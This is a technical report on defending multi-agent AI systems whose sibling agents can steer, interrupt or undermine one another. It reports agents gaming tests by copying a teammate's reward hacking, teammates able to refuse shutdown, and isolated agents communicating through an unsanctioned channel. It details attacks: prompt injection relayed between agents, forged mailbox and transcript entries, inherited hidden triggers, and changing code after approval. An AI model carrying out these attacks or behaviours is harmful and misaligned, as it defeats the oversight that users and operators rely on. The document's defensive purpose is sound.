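A parent can allow direct messages between a specific pair of siblings, but only for stated kinds of content and with a log entry before the first message. The rules on siblings' state take effect when a third agent joins the group, before it starts running. For a parent with one child, that is when siblings first exist.

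A child that is running short of budget can ask a coordinator for more and name the sibling that should give it up. If the policy permits the transfer, the coordinator replaces both agents' credentials, giving the child a larger budget and the sibling a smaller one. The sibling does not have to agree. An injected Reader could therefore ask for Checker's budget, and only the policy would prevent Checker from running out. I would not allow agents with a checking role to be donors.

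The budget rule for new agents also has a gap. A child's budget must fit within what its parent has left, but the spawning procedure checks only tools, depth and actions. A developer who followed the steps literally could therefore grant 60 units three times, whatever the parent had left.

Sato also argues that narrower mandates prevent confused-deputy attacks, because the system rejects any action outside an agent's mandate. But when Reader persuades Builder to run a command, the command passes this check because Builder's mandate includes the shell. The default ban on messages between siblings helps more, although Parent could still relay Reader's request.

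Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *InterSAGE*, propose a different limit. A child's permissions and expiry must stay within its parent's, a configured ceiling limits how deep delegation can go, and a protected component keeps each agent's private key. When two agents open a session, they can use only the rights that both have:

*S*(session) = *S*(policy) ∩ *S*(*a*) ∩ *S*(*b*)

*S* stands for a set of rights, and the agent that receives the request can optionally set the policy. The formula is symmetrical but gives different results for parents and siblings. Parent can do everything Builder can, so their session can include all of Builder's rights. Reader has web access, while Builder has the code and a shell. They have no rights in common, so their session includes no rights and Reader can't use it to run a command.

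The rule is too strict for siblings that provide services to one another. If Checker can read code but not change it, it can't use a session to have Builder fix a bug. The rule also doesn't help when siblings start with the same rights, as they often do, because the session then includes all of those rights. And if Reader sends a message that persuades Builder to act outside the session, Builder may still use its own credentials.

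Sharma and Shah (2026), in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, say that a delegated scope must not exceed the parent's and that the system must record the delegation. They point out that ordinary logs can list every call without showing which delegation it came under. The limit on scope would not have prevented Reader from handing its right to Builder, but the delegation record would help an investigator find out that Builder used it.

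In L3M, only an agent's ancestors or a human can grant it rights, so Reader can't issue a grant to Builder, even if a web page causes Reader's model to request one. The machine-checked bound on descendants' rights covers only L3M's own records. An outside cloud service applies its own rules about what a credential allows, so a human still has to choose carefully which credentials to give each agent.

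| Proposal | Status | Rule between siblings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Song and colleagues | Individual draft, version 02; intended as experimental; expires 31 December 2026 | In group mode, separate tokens whose limits add up to no more than the group's |
| Sato | Individual draft, version 05; intended for the standards track; expires 7 March 2027 | No direct messages, access to state or budget transfers by default |
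| Zou and colleagues | Design paper, with proofs and performance tests still to come | A session includes only rights that both agents have |
| Sharma and Shah | Architecture proposal, draft 0.8, with a reference implementation in progress | The delegation bound compares parent and child |
| Eisenach and colleagues | Running system, which they tested on command-line tasks | No mail by default, and no grants from one sibling to another |

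### Revocation and its delays

If Parent discovers that a web page has compromised Reader through prompt injection, it needs to withdraw Reader's credentials from every service that accepts them. The delay depends on how often each service, or Reader itself, has to contact the issuer.

| Method | Longest delay | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One-hour token, no online check | 1 hour | One renewal an hour for each child |
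| Five-minute token, no online check | 5 minutes | 12 renewals an hour for each child |
| Online check, with the answer kept for 30 seconds | 30 seconds | Frequent checks |
| Online check on every request | Roughly one network round trip | Requests fail when the issuer is unreachable |

With short expiry, Parent tells the issuer to stop renewing Reader's token and waits for the current one to run out. If Parent is equally likely to act at any point in a token's lifetime, the average wait is half that lifetime. Twenty children with five-minute tokens make 240 renewals an hour, a small load for a server, but an agent can do a great deal of damage in five minutes.

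Lee and Lee's design checks every action against the contract. Storing the policy server's answers lets the agents keep working if the server goes down, but it again delays revocation. Cancelling the contract cuts off every agent under it, so cutting off only Reader means amending the contract.

Sato's system marks a parent's credential and all its descendants' credentials as revoked in one step. Sessions using those credentials can continue for up to 30 seconds in a single region, or longer if the operator declares a higher limit. The June version of Sato's draft describes how an attacker could use that time to finish an irreversible action, so it requires a fresh check of the revocation list before each such action.

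I think the right compromise for most agent systems is short expiry for ordinary reads and an online check before a payment, deletion or publication. This leaves a small gap, because Parent may revoke the credential between the check and the action. The harness can close the gap for actions on its own records by making the check and the action one atomic step, but it can't do so for a payment at another company's bank.

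Revoking a parent's credential doesn't always revoke its children's. Token exchange creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one, so each deployment has to decide whether revoking the old token also revokes the new one. In the draft by Song and colleagues, a lead agent that ends a task revokes the group token and "optionally" the members' tokens, so a child could keep a working credential for a task that has ended. With macaroons, the host can reject everything derived from identifier "731", but to reject only Reader's copy, it needs a caveat that identifies that copy.

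Revocation that follows the chain of delegation has the same drawback as switching off a shared forwarder. If Builder got a right through Reader, revoking Reader's right also takes it from Builder, perhaps in the middle of a job.

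## Messages between siblings: requests, orders and consent

Withholding rights and credentials from Reader doesn't stop it from asking Builder for help. If Reader can send Builder text, Builder may follow instructions in it, using rights that Parent properly gave Builder.

Developers who let sibling agents message but not control each other want those messages to be requests, which the receiver can refuse. An order differs because the harness carries it out whatever the target's model outputs. For example, when one agent interrupts another in OpenAI's beta, the server stops the target's turn without requiring the target's consent. But a request has the same effect as an order if the receiving model always agrees to it.

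### How a request becomes an order

*Multi-Agent v2 in Codex CLI* (2026), a guide to OpenAI's coding agent, gives an example of a useful message. One agent tells the agent working on a website's front end that the server's replies now include an extra field and that it should update its components.

The first part is a fact and the second is an instruction. But the fact alone would probably have the same effect, because a competent front-end agent that learns of the new field will update its code. A filter that removed instructions and let facts through would therefore achieve little. A false report from Reader about which library the project needs could lead Builder to install the wrong one without any instruction.

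If Builder obeys its siblings, Reader's power depends on what Builder can do without approval. Let *A*(Builder) be that part of *P*(Builder). Through messages alone, Reader can then bring about anything in:

*P*(Reader) ∪ *A*(Builder), where *A*(Builder) ⊆ *P*(Builder)

If the user has to approve every shell command, the shell isn't in *A*(Builder), and an attacker has to get past the user as well as Builder's model. If Builder never needs approval, *A*(Builder) is the same as *P*(Builder), and messaging Builder is as powerful as steering it.

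Models don't always obey, but a compromised sibling can keep trying, so a low success rate per message gives little protection without a limit on the number of messages. If Builder follows a bad message with probability *q*, and the attempts are independent, at least one of *n* messages succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. For *q* = 5% and *n* = 20, that is about 64%. Real attempts aren't independent, since Builder may become more suspicious after the first few, or Reader may learn from the refusals.

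A harness can handle a message from Reader to Builder like this:

1. The harness adds the sender's name.
2. It delivers the text as information only. The text can't answer an approval prompt, and the harness doesn't run any command in it.
3. Builder's model decides what to do.
4. If Builder tries to act, the harness checks the action against Builder's own permissions and asks the user where necessary.

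Everything except Builder's decision happens outside the model, but these checks only stop Reader from getting Builder to exceed Builder's permissions. They don't stop the original attack, in which Builder ran a command in a shell it was allowed to use.

### Claude Code's agent teams

Claude Code has an experimental feature called agent teams, which is off by default. The main session is the lead (the parent, in this report's terms), and the agents it spawns are teammates (siblings). According to Anthropic, when the feature is on, a child that Claude names during ordinary delegation also starts as a teammate. A team can therefore form without the user asking for one.

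Only the lead can manage the team, and it keeps that role for the whole session. Teammates can't spawn their own teammates, but they can all message one another by name. A developer can't easily restrict who messages whom. In the default display mode, Claude Code leaves the messaging tool available even if a teammate's role definition excludes it, so role definitions can't stop Reader from messaging Builder while letting Checker do so.

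Claude Code tells the receiver that a message came from another Claude session, not from the user. A teammate can't approve a permission prompt or give consent on the user's behalf. Teammates' permission prompts appear in the lead's session, where the user answers them.

Similar rules apply between sessions that a user starts separately. Anthropic's *Message your other Claude Code sessions* is clearer about which rules the harness enforces and which it only tells the model to follow:

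| Rule | How Claude Code applies it |
| --- | --- |
| The receiver learns that a message came from another session | The harness adds the label, but the model has to take notice of it |
| A command in the message, such as `/compact`, doesn't run | Harness |
| A message can't answer an approval prompt | Harness |
| The receiver needs the user's approval for anything beyond its permissions | Harness |
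| The receiver must not change permission settings because a peer asked | Instruction to the receiving model |
| The sender must not ask a peer for an action that it was refused | Instruction to the sending model |

The last rule is the weakest, because it relies on the agent most likely to break it. If a web page has compromised Reader, an instruction to Reader's model not to pass on refused actions may have no effect. The documentation on teams uses stronger wording, saying that a teammate "can't" relay a refused action. But it also says that the same rules apply to separate sessions, and Anthropic describes this rule as an instruction there.

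A harness could enforce part of the rule by recording refusals. If the user refuses to let Reader delete a folder, the harness could block the same command from Builder and Checker until the user decides otherwise. This works for identical commands, but Builder could delete the folder with a different one. The harness would also have to distinguish actions the user refused from actions Reader merely lacks the tools for. Reader's lack of a shell is no reason to stop Builder from running the tests when Reader reports a new version of a library.

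Claude Code has a further check in auto mode, which replaces permission prompts with a classifier. Anthropic says the classifier reviews each message between agents before delivery and can block it. The classifier also treats an agent's claim that the user approved something as untrusted. This is a real enforcement point because Reader can't skip it. But the classifier has to interpret each message, so it can make mistakes, and Anthropic's guide to teams gives no error rates.

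### Permissions that siblings share

The check on Builder's own permissions is only useful if Builder sometimes has to ask for permission. Teammates generally start in the lead's permission mode, and the lead can't choose a different mode for each teammate when it spawns them. If the user has turned off permission checks for the lead, they are off for every teammate too, so *A*(Builder) equals *P*(Builder).

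When prompts are on, the lead's user can get a lot of them, so Anthropic suggests approving common operations in advance. This is reasonable advice, but it adds each approved operation to *A*(Builder), and any sibling that Builder believes can then use it through Builder.

A teammate that starts in plan mode can only read until it has sent the lead a plan. Claude Code automatically approves the plan when it arrives, without the lead reviewing it. The teammate's later edits and commands still go through the usual permission checks, so the approval means only that the teammate has finished planning.

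For separate sessions, the user can choose whether to accept, hold or refuse incoming messages. If the user hasn't chosen, Claude Code compares the two sessions:

| | Receiver normally has to ask permission | Receiver bypasses permission prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Sender normally has to ask permission** | Deliver | Hold for the user's approval |
| **Sender bypasses permission prompts** | Hold for the user's approval | Deliver |

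The rule in the top right cell addresses the confused deputy problem by stopping a restricted session from quietly passing work to an unrestricted one. It would have no effect between siblings that all start in the lead's mode, because the sender's and receiver's modes would always match. A useful version for siblings would have to compare individual permissions, and might hold messages from any agent that reads web pages to any agent with a shell.

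Anthropic says that when separate sessions message each other, the receiving session limits each sender's message rate, drops identical messages that arrive close together, and queues at most 50 for Claude to read. These limits are mainly meant to stop message loops, but they also make it harder for a compromised session to get a request accepted by repeating it.

### Work that a sibling can pick up, and a stop that it can refuse

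A teammate can give a sibling work without sending a message. In sessions with task tools, the team shares a task list. The lead normally creates the tasks, and a teammate that finishes one can claim the next without being told. In the default display mode, Claude Code also gives teammates a tool for creating tasks, so Reader could add a task and wait for Builder to claim it.

Developers can set up a Claude Code hook that runs whenever an agent creates a task and can reject the task. If the hook can identify the creator, it could refuse all tasks from Reader or, less strictly, send them to the user for review.

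To shut down a teammate, the lead must send a request, which the teammate can accept or reject with an explanation. This lets Builder finish if it is halfway through changing a database, but if Builder is compromised, its own model still decides whether it stops.

The user can stop a teammate by selecting it in the main terminal and pressing a key. Anthropic's guide to teams doesn't describe a way for the lead to stop a teammate that refuses to shut down. A parent that works without a user watching needs one. Unix systems have two signals for stopping a running program. The program can respond to the first by saving its work, but it can't block the second. A harness could likewise let Parent ask Builder to stop, wait a minute, and then end Builder's run.

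### OpenAI's six actions

OpenAI's multi-agent beta gives agents six actions: spawn another agent, send a message, assign a follow-up task, wait for an update, interrupt an agent, and list the agents in the tree. OpenAI's November 2026 guide says both the root agent and its descendants have these actions. It describes interruption as stopping "another agent's active turn". The guide mentions no rule that restricts interruptions or follow-up tasks to the caller's own descendants.

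Without such a limit, Reader can steer Builder by interrupting it and then assigning it a follow-up task. Reader could also keep interrupting Checker so that the tests never finish.

In early 2026, a code change to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, introduced addresses that show each agent's ancestry. According to the description of the change, *feat: change multi-agent to use path-like system instead of uuids*, "Any agent can contact any agents using the path". The tools for sending input to an agent and for closing one both use the same lookup code, which converts an address into an agent's internal ID and also accepts a raw ID. The change does not add a check to either tool that the target descends from the calling agent. At that time, an agent could also interrupt the target when sending it input.

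*Codex Source Dive (III)*, a developer's account of the code, explains that one control object serves the whole tree and can message, interrupt and list any agent in it. OpenAI's developers later removed the interrupt option from Codex's plain message tool but kept it in the tool for assigning tasks. This change separates messages from control more clearly, but it doesn't limit which agents can use the tool that can interrupt.

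OpenAI's *Agents*, the reference for the company's newer interface, has records for requests to send input to an agent, interrupt it, resume it or close it. Each record names the sender and recipient, so the harness could check whether one descends from the other using its own record of the tree. But the descriptions of these requests don't mention this check.

Even so, OpenAI's servers may currently reject interruptions between siblings under a rule that OpenAI hasn't documented. A developer can test this by telling one child agent to interrupt another while both do harmless tasks. Until then, it's safer to assume that siblings can interrupt and redirect each other.

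Each message is labelled with its type, sender and recipient, but not with whether the sender has authority over the recipient. A new task from a sibling has the same type as one from the parent, so only the sender's address distinguishes them. OpenAI gives every agent fixed instructions that describe all agents as equally capable members of a team with the same tools. These instructions don't include a rule that a child should put its parent's tasks before a sibling's. Developers can add that rule, but a model may not follow it.

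### When every agent has the same tools

In OpenAI's beta, every agent in the tree has access to the tools that the developer configured for the request. *P*(Reader) therefore equals *P*(Builder), and Reader gains no new tools by steering Builder. But the developer also can't give Builder a shell without giving Reader one, so if a web page compromises Reader, Reader can use the shell without going through Builder.

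Developers can restore some separation between agents for tools that run in their own application. OpenAI's servers send each tool call to the application with the name of the agent that made it, so the application can refuse shell commands from `/root/reader`. But Reader could get around this by persuading Builder to run the command, which would then arrive under Builder's name.

The application can't easily detect this because OpenAI encrypts the messages between agents, leaving only the sender and recipient visible. It also can't block an interruption or follow-up task, because OpenAI's servers carry out those actions and only send the application a record. In the newer interface, OpenAI doesn't support application-run tools for child agents, so even the check on Reader's shell commands isn't available there.

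Approval prompts can also hide where a request came from. OpenAI's Codex shows the user which agent is requesting approval and lets the user open that agent's conversation before deciding. If Reader has persuaded Builder to run a command, the prompt names Builder, and the user has to open the conversation to find out that the idea came from Reader. A better prompt would show that Builder received a message from Reader earlier in the same turn, and that Reader had been reading web pages.

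The two products compare as follows:

| | Claude Code's agent teams, October 2026 | OpenAI's beta, November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Messages between siblings | Allowed by name | Allowed by address |
| Assigning a sibling work | Possible through messages or the shared task list | A dedicated action, with no documented limit except for the root |
| Interrupting a sibling | The guide to teams describes this only for the user | A dedicated action, with no documented limit |
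| Terminating a sibling | The lead can ask, and the user can stop a teammate directly | Not one of the six actions |
| Different tools for each sibling | Possible through role definitions | Not possible for configured tools, though the application can refuse some calls |

### Do models trust their peers too much?

*The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci et al., 2025) tested whether models would install and run malicious software when the request came directly in the prompt, through a document that the agent retrieved, or through another agent. In the first version of the paper, 7 of 17 models complied with the direct request, 9 with the document and 14 with the other agent. At least 7 models therefore refused the direct request but complied when it came from another agent.

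The gap was much smaller in a later version of the paper, which covered 18 models. Of these, 17 complied with the direct request, 15 with the document and all 18 with the peer, so at most one model refused the direct request but obeyed the peer. The later results still show that a peer's request was dangerous, but they are weaker evidence that models trust peers more than users. All the models are more than a year old, so the percentages may not apply to current ones.

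Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, studied whole systems instead of single requests. They put hostile content where one agent would read it and measured how often the system ran the attacker's code. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, attacks from web pages succeeded in 58% to 90% of trials, depending on the orchestrator, the component that decides which agent acts next. With some combinations of model and orchestrator, attacks succeeded every time. The attacks could work even when the individual agents resisted prompt injection or refused harmful actions.

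An orchestrator performs many of the same functions as a parent agent, so these results also apply to requests that Parent relays. If developers ban messages between siblings and have Parent relay everything instead, Builder may trust a request more because it comes from Parent. The ban helps only if Parent checks or narrows the requests it relays.

The newest of these experiments concern imitation. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments on agents that cheat to get credit for a task, using six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Among agents that seldom cheated on their own, 94% cheated after they saw a teammate get away with it. Rejecting the teammate's cheat reduced this only slightly, and agents went on to cheat at other tasks.

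Vaid also placed agents in networks of 256. Of those with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. This comparison doesn't by itself show who influenced whom, but the experiments in which agents first saw a teammate cheat do show that the teammate influenced them.

Copying a teammate's cheating is a different problem from a hijacked Reader, because the teammate doesn't have to ask for anything and the agent that copies it uses only its own permissions. Sender labels, consent rules and permission checks therefore don't help. If Builder passes a test by writing the expected answers into the code, and Checker sees Parent accept this, Checker may start to take shortcuts too. Parent can reduce the risk by keeping Builder's methods out of Checker's messages and having a fixed program run the tests. These experiments measured cheating, so the 94% doesn't measure how often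 Builder would run a malicious command for a sibling.

### When direct messages are worth the risk

Siblings can use each other's findings while they work. If Checker finds that Builder's last change broke the login page, Builder should know before it writes more code that depends on the change. In its guide, Anthropic also suggests using a team for difficult bugs, with several teammates investigating different causes and trying to disprove one another's theories, because a single agent tends to stop at the first plausible explanation. The argument is sensible, but the guide includes no measurements of how much the debate helps.

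Direct messages also save the parent work, though not much in a small team. Anthropic recommends starting with three to five teammates, and a parent can probably relay messages for a team that size. Speed is a better reason for direct messages, since Parent may be in the middle of a long task when Checker finds the fault.

The risk depends heavily on who sends the message and who receives it. Checker's test results are useful to Builder, and Checker doesn't normally read strangers' web pages, although Builder's code or a test's output could still contain hostile text. Reader reads such pages all the time, so its messages are much more dangerous. A developer could let Checker write to Builder directly but send Reader's findings through Parent. That would be slower, and Parent would have to examine the findings, not just forward them.

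Another option is to restrict the form of the message. Checker could send only the name of a test, the result and the version of the code it tested. Reader could send the name of a library and a version number, which the harness would check against an official list before delivering them. Builder would still have to decide what to do, but Reader could do little to persuade it. As with L3M's fixed answers, siblings couldn't explain an unexpected problem this way and would have to take it to Parent.

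Developers can also let siblings send messages without letting them start work. If Reader can send only OpenAI's plain message and not the follow-up task, it can't restart Builder after Builder has finished. But it can still influence Builder while Builder is working, so Builder's riskiest commands need approval from someone who knows where the request came from.

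## Indirect control through shared files, memory and credentials

The harness may correctly refuse every "steer" and "terminate" request between siblings, but Builder's shell commands and Checker's tests still run as ordinary programs. The operating system has its own rules about which program may stop another or change its files, and most of those rules don't depend on which agent spawned which.

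*Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026), a survey, organises the field around five boundaries, including one between agents and one between an agent and the environment where its commands run. A check on the "terminate" tool guards only the boundary between agents, and the other is often unguarded. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, observe that whatever an agent's model outputs runs with the full authority of the user who started the agent.

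### Programs under one user account

Unix programs can stop one another by sending signals. According to Linux man-pages' *kill(2)*, an ordinary process may signal another if the sender's real or effective user ID matches the target's real or saved user ID. In practice, a process can signal any other process run by the same user, whichever process created it. If Builder is compiling the project, Checker's shell can kill the compiler. A single call with a target of −1 signals every process the caller may signal, except the caller itself and the system's first process.

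How the harness runs its agents determines what else Checker can affect. *Quine* (2026) points out that frameworks often keep all their agents as objects inside one process, so the agents lose the separation that the operating system provides between processes. Claude Code's default display mode runs every teammate inside the user's main terminal. In that mode, Checker can't send a signal to Builder's loop alone, but it may be able to end the process that runs the lead and all the siblings.

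A legitimate stop request can also fail to end the intended process. Li and colleagues found that a task ID in the agents they studied identifies a wrapper rather than the process that does the work. If the harness ends only the wrapper, Builder's command may keep running while Parent treats it as stopped.

A debugger is more powerful than a signal. It can read another program's memory, including any passwords there, and alter what the program does next, so attaching one is closer to steering than to terminating. Linux kernel documentation's *Yama* describes an optional security module that restricts this, with four settings:

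| Setting | Who may attach a debugger to a running process |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | Any process of the same user, with a few exceptions |
| 1 | Only an ancestor of the target, unless the target names another process |
| 2 | Only a process with a special privilege |
| 3 | Nobody, and no one can change the setting back |

Yama's setting 1 applies the descent rule to debugging. The documentation gives the example of a compromised chat program that attaches to the user's browser or login sessions to collect more credentials, which is much like one sibling attacking another. Checker's commands can't attach to Builder's commands or to the harness, because they are not ancestors of either. But Yama doesn't cover signals, so Checker can still kill the compiler.

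Under the exception in setting 1, the target consents to being inspected. Firefox and Chromium use it to let their crash handlers inspect them. This is safe enough when fixed code makes the choice, but a message might cause Builder's model to grant access to the wrong sibling. In an agent system, the parent or the harness should therefore grant such exceptions, rather than the target.

### Separate accounts, namespaces and containers

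If Builder and Checker run their commands under separate user accounts, the operating system's ordinary rules prevent them from signalling or debugging each other's programs, and file permissions can protect each one's files. The same rules also restrict the parent, because a harness under a third account can't stop either sibling's programs without a special privilege, so a small trusted component usually has to stop them.

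Process namespaces fit the tree better. A process namespace is a group of processes with its own numbering, and namespaces form a tree, according to Linux man-pages' *pid_namespaces(7)*. A process can see and signal only the processes in its own namespace and in those below it. If the harness starts each sibling's commands in a separate namespace below the harness's own, the siblings' commands can't see each other, but the harness can stop them all. The kernel, the core of the operating system, then enforces the wider reading of the descent rule, in which any ancestor has control.

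When the first process in a namespace ends, the kernel kills all the others there and refuses to start new ones, so Builder's commands can't escape a cascading stop by launching a replacement. The first process also can't block a forced stop from an ancestor namespace. Without these rules, the harness would have to prevent both itself.

Process namespaces don't separate files or network connections, but a container combines several kinds of separation. For example, Eclipse Enclave gives each agent session a container with its own files, process tree and network, and shares only user-mounted folders with the host.

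| Arrangement | Can Checker kill Builder's programs? | Can Checker change Builder's files? | Can the harness stop both? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One account | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One account with Yama setting 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Separate accounts | No | Only where file permissions allow it | Only with extra privilege |
| Separate process namespaces, one account | No | Yes | Yes, from a namespace above |
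| Separate containers | No | Only in folders mounted in both | Yes, from the host |

Containers still share the host's kernel, and *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) warns that a single kernel flaw can let a program escape. For agents that run generated code, it recommends gVisor, which puts a second kernel between the program and the host's, or Kata Containers, which runs each group of containers in its own small virtual machine. gVisor slows programs that call the kernel often.

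A developer also has to check how many containers the harness creates. In May 2026, OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* listed sandboxing as off by default. Once a developer switched it on, the default was one container per agent, not per session. "Agent" here means a configured identity, and several children can run under the same one, so Reader, Builder and Checker could all share one container. Setting the scope to "session" puts them in separate containers, but they still share files if each container mounts the same workspace with write access. The "isolated" mode for spawning a child only gives the child a fresh conversation, so it doesn't separate containers or files.

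Separate sandboxes can also share a service that carries messages between them. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, an August report for the evaluator METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unsanctioned channel.

### A common working directory

The most ordinary problem with a shared directory is that siblings overwrite each other's work. Anthropic warns of this for agent teams and advises giving each teammate different files. This convention relies on agents cooperating, so a compromised agent can ignore it.

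One agent can also control another through shared files. When Checker tests code that Builder has written, that code runs with access to whatever files and logins Checker's commands can reach. Builder can therefore use that access without sending Checker a message. Separate directories don't solve this, because Checker has to run the code to do its job. The tests need to run in a container with no logins, and something outside the container should record the result, because Builder's code could otherwise record a false pass.

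A file can still have effects after the agent that wrote it has been terminated. In an experiment on access control, Cai and colleagues told an OpenClaw child agent to make a disguised program executable, run it, and add it to the list of programs that start when the user logs in. The child did all three, and the program ran after the next restart. Terminating the child would not have removed the program. Running the child in a container without access to the user's home directory would have stopped it from adding the program to the list.

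For code, the usual way to separate siblings is a Git worktree, a second working directory with its own branch. Anthropic's *Run parallel sessions with worktrees* describes how a child can get one automatically. Claude Code then blocks the child from editing files in the main copy or pointing Git commands at it. It also refuses commands when it can't determine whether their Git operations stay inside the worktree.

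These checks prevent accidents well, but the worktrees still share the repository's `.git` directory, which holds the project's history and branches. One sibling's Git commands can change records that the others rely on. Git can also run scripts from that directory automatically, for example when someone commits. If Builder could edit such a script, the next sibling to commit would run it. Giving each sibling a separate clone, with its own `.git` directory, prevents this.

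### Messages and transcripts on disk

Claude Code stores each teammate's incoming messages, including shutdown requests, in a JSON file in the user's home directory. When it reads the file, it checks the format of every entry and removes those that don't match. Anthropic doesn't describe any check that the named sender wrote the entry. If Checker can write to Builder's file from its shell, it could probably add an order that appears to come from the lead.

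Transcripts are riskier. All three command-line agents that Li and colleagues tested accepted a forged record in a saved transcript as a message from the user when the session resumed. A sibling that can edit Builder's transcript might therefore give Builder instructions with the user's authority. The harness would not identify these instructions as a sibling's message, so the rules on what a sibling's message can approve would not apply.

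The harness should keep mailboxes, task lists and transcripts in a location that no agent's commands can write to. Signing each entry would also work, but only if the siblings can't read the key, so a key stored under the same user account would add little protection.

### A trigger that a child inherited

An operating system gives each process its own memory. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) found no deliberate equivalent in the agents it examined, where successive tools add their results to the same conversation. A child agent created by forking receives a copy of that entire conversation.

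In the "popcorn" test by Cai and colleagues, a joke-telling child agent obeyed a trigger set in its parent's session. After spawning the child, the researchers changed the contents of the file that the trigger pointed to. The child read out the new contents, so it had inherited a working instruction and wasn't repeating something its parent had read.

The researchers set the trigger themselves, but a sibling could plant one through their common parent:

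1. Reader's report repeats a hostile instruction from a web page.
2. The report becomes part of Parent's conversation.
3. Parent spawns Builder with a copy of that conversation.
4. Builder has the instruction before it starts its first task.

Reader can only reach siblings that Parent spawns later. Once Builder has its copy of Parent's conversation, deleting the hostile instruction from the original doesn't remove it from the copy. The simplest defence is to start each child with a fresh conversation and a newly written task, though Parent might still copy the instruction into the task.

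Cai and colleagues propose a filter for cases where a child needs some of the history. The harness divides the parent's memory into segments and labels each one "public", "task-local" or "privileged". A child with role *ρ*(*b*) gets only the segments that its role is cleared for:

*m*(*b*) = { seg ∈ *m*(*a*) : clearance of *ρ*(*b*) ≥ label of seg }

In the popcorn test, the trigger would count as task-local to the parent, and the joke-teller's role would lack clearance for it. Most of the difficulty is in labelling segments accurately, which Cai and colleagues leave open.

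The labels also don't protect against prompt injection, because they rank text only by how secret it is. A hostile web page would count as public, so every child would receive it. Builder, the child with the shell, would inherit more of the parent's memory than Reader because it has higher clearance. The filter needs a second label for where the text came from, so that the harness can withhold web content from any child that can run commands.

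### A file marked safe after it had changed

The other memory experiment used a file containing the word "SAFE". The main agent had to read the file, confirm the word and write "VERIFIED_SAFE" in a second file. Meanwhile, a child agent called "clown" overwrote the first file with "COMPROMISED". At the end, the second file still contained "VERIFIED_SAFE", and neither agent had learned what the other had done.

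Ordinary programs have the same weakness when one program checks something and another changes it before anyone acts on the check. The experiment involved a parent and child, but it needed only a shared file, so it applies equally to siblings. Builder could wait for Checker to approve the code and then change it. Parent would then publish the new version with an approval Checker had given to the old one, even though Builder had not influenced Checker.

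Cai and colleagues propose an append-only log of revisions that parents and children can all see. Each entry records an update or a revocation. Before an agent *b* acts on an item *c* that it received at time *t*₀, it checks the log:

valid(*c*, *b*, *t*₀) ⇔ the log has no entry (revoke, segment of *c*, *t*) with *t* > *t*₀

As written, the formula would miss the clown's change, because it checks only for revocations and, according to Cai and colleagues, the harness would log the change as an update. For shared files, the formula has to check for both revocations and updates. It also has to count only those made since the agent last read the file, or the agent would keep getting the same warning after reading the new version.

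There are further limits:

- **The model may ignore the warning.** Cai and colleagues suggest putting the check in the code that writes the result, which can reject an outdated verdict whatever the model does. The check and the write then have to be one atomic step.
- **A shell can bypass the log.** If Builder changes the file with a shell command, the harness may not record an update unless it also watches the filesystem.
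- **Revoking text doesn't erase it.** A hostile instruction stays in the child's conversation, where the model can still follow it, until the harness rebuilds the conversation without it.
- **A sibling can cause endless rechecking.** If Builder keeps changing the file, Checker never finishes.

For code, a simpler method covers most of this. Git identifies each commit, or saved version, by a hash of its contents. Checker tests one commit and reports its hash with the result, and Parent publishes only that commit. If Builder changes anything, the new version has a different hash, so Checker's approval doesn't apply to it.

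### Shared logins and approvals

An outside service can't tell apart siblings that use the same login, so Reader could delete a branch that Builder had uploaded or cancel a test run that Checker had started. Reader could also lock Builder and Checker out by changing the account's settings.

OpenClaw lets every child fall back on a shared pool of logins, and no setting turns this off. An agent identity's own login takes priority if it conflicts with a shared one, so a developer can give Reader a weaker login for the code host. But the developer can't block Reader's access by giving it no login, because Reader then gets the shared one.

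A developer can still keep the shared pool nearly empty, store stronger logins under a separate identity and spawn Builder under that identity. This protects the logins only if Reader's commands can't read the folder that holds them. A safer arrangement is to keep the logins in a separate program that makes the requests itself, as *CapSeal* does, and to give each sibling its own account at the service.

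In Claude Code, permission settings spread between siblings in a similar way. A teammate that starts in the lead's permission mode may act before the user gives it a stricter one. If the user answers "Yes, and don't ask again" to a shell command in one worktree, Claude Code saves the rule for the main copy and every other worktree of that repository, and the rule remains after the worktree is deleted. A user who approves a command for Builder may therefore also be approving it for Checker. Approving commands one at a time avoids this but produces more prompts.

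### A shared budget

Siblings can use up shared resources besides paid calls. By default, OpenClaw runs at most eight child agents at once across the whole server. If Reader, Builder and Checker are all running and Reader spawns the five children it is allowed, all eight places are full. Builder then has to wait to start Linter. Reader's children may hold their places for a long time, because OpenClaw sets no time limit on a child's run by default.

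Containers don't automatically prevent this kind of interference. *ToolSched* (2026) notes that agents on one machine compete for its resources, which makes some commands fail or run slowly, and that an agent in a container doesn't normally know the others exist. If Builder's compiler runs out of memory, Builder may therefore look for a fault in the code. Capping each container's memory and processor time would reduce this interference, much as fixed shares do for paid calls. The harness should also reserve some places for each sibling's children.

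### What isolation costs

Siblings that don't share a conversation have to learn the same things separately. Each Claude Code teammate loads the project's instructions separately, and Anthropic says the cost grows in proportion to the number of teammates. The parent also has to write a fuller task description, because a new child doesn't have the user's earlier messages. If the parent leaves out a detail, the child may do the wrong work.

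Separate worktrees stop siblings from overwriting each other's files, but if Builder and another sibling both change the login page, someone later has to reconcile the two versions and test the result. Setting up a worktree also takes time, since a new one lacks the project's installed libraries and any files that Git doesn't track. Claude Code can copy untracked files automatically, but these often contain passwords, and copying them into every worktree gives all the siblings the same secrets again.

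Isolation also makes sharing slower than reading from the same folder. By default, a new Claude Code worktree starts from the main branch on the remote server, so Checker's worktree would not contain Builder's latest changes. Its tests could then pass on code that Builder had already replaced. Builder has to commit its work, and Checker has to fetch that commit before testing it. The commit also gives Checker a version that won't change during testing, which it needs to reach a reliable verdict.

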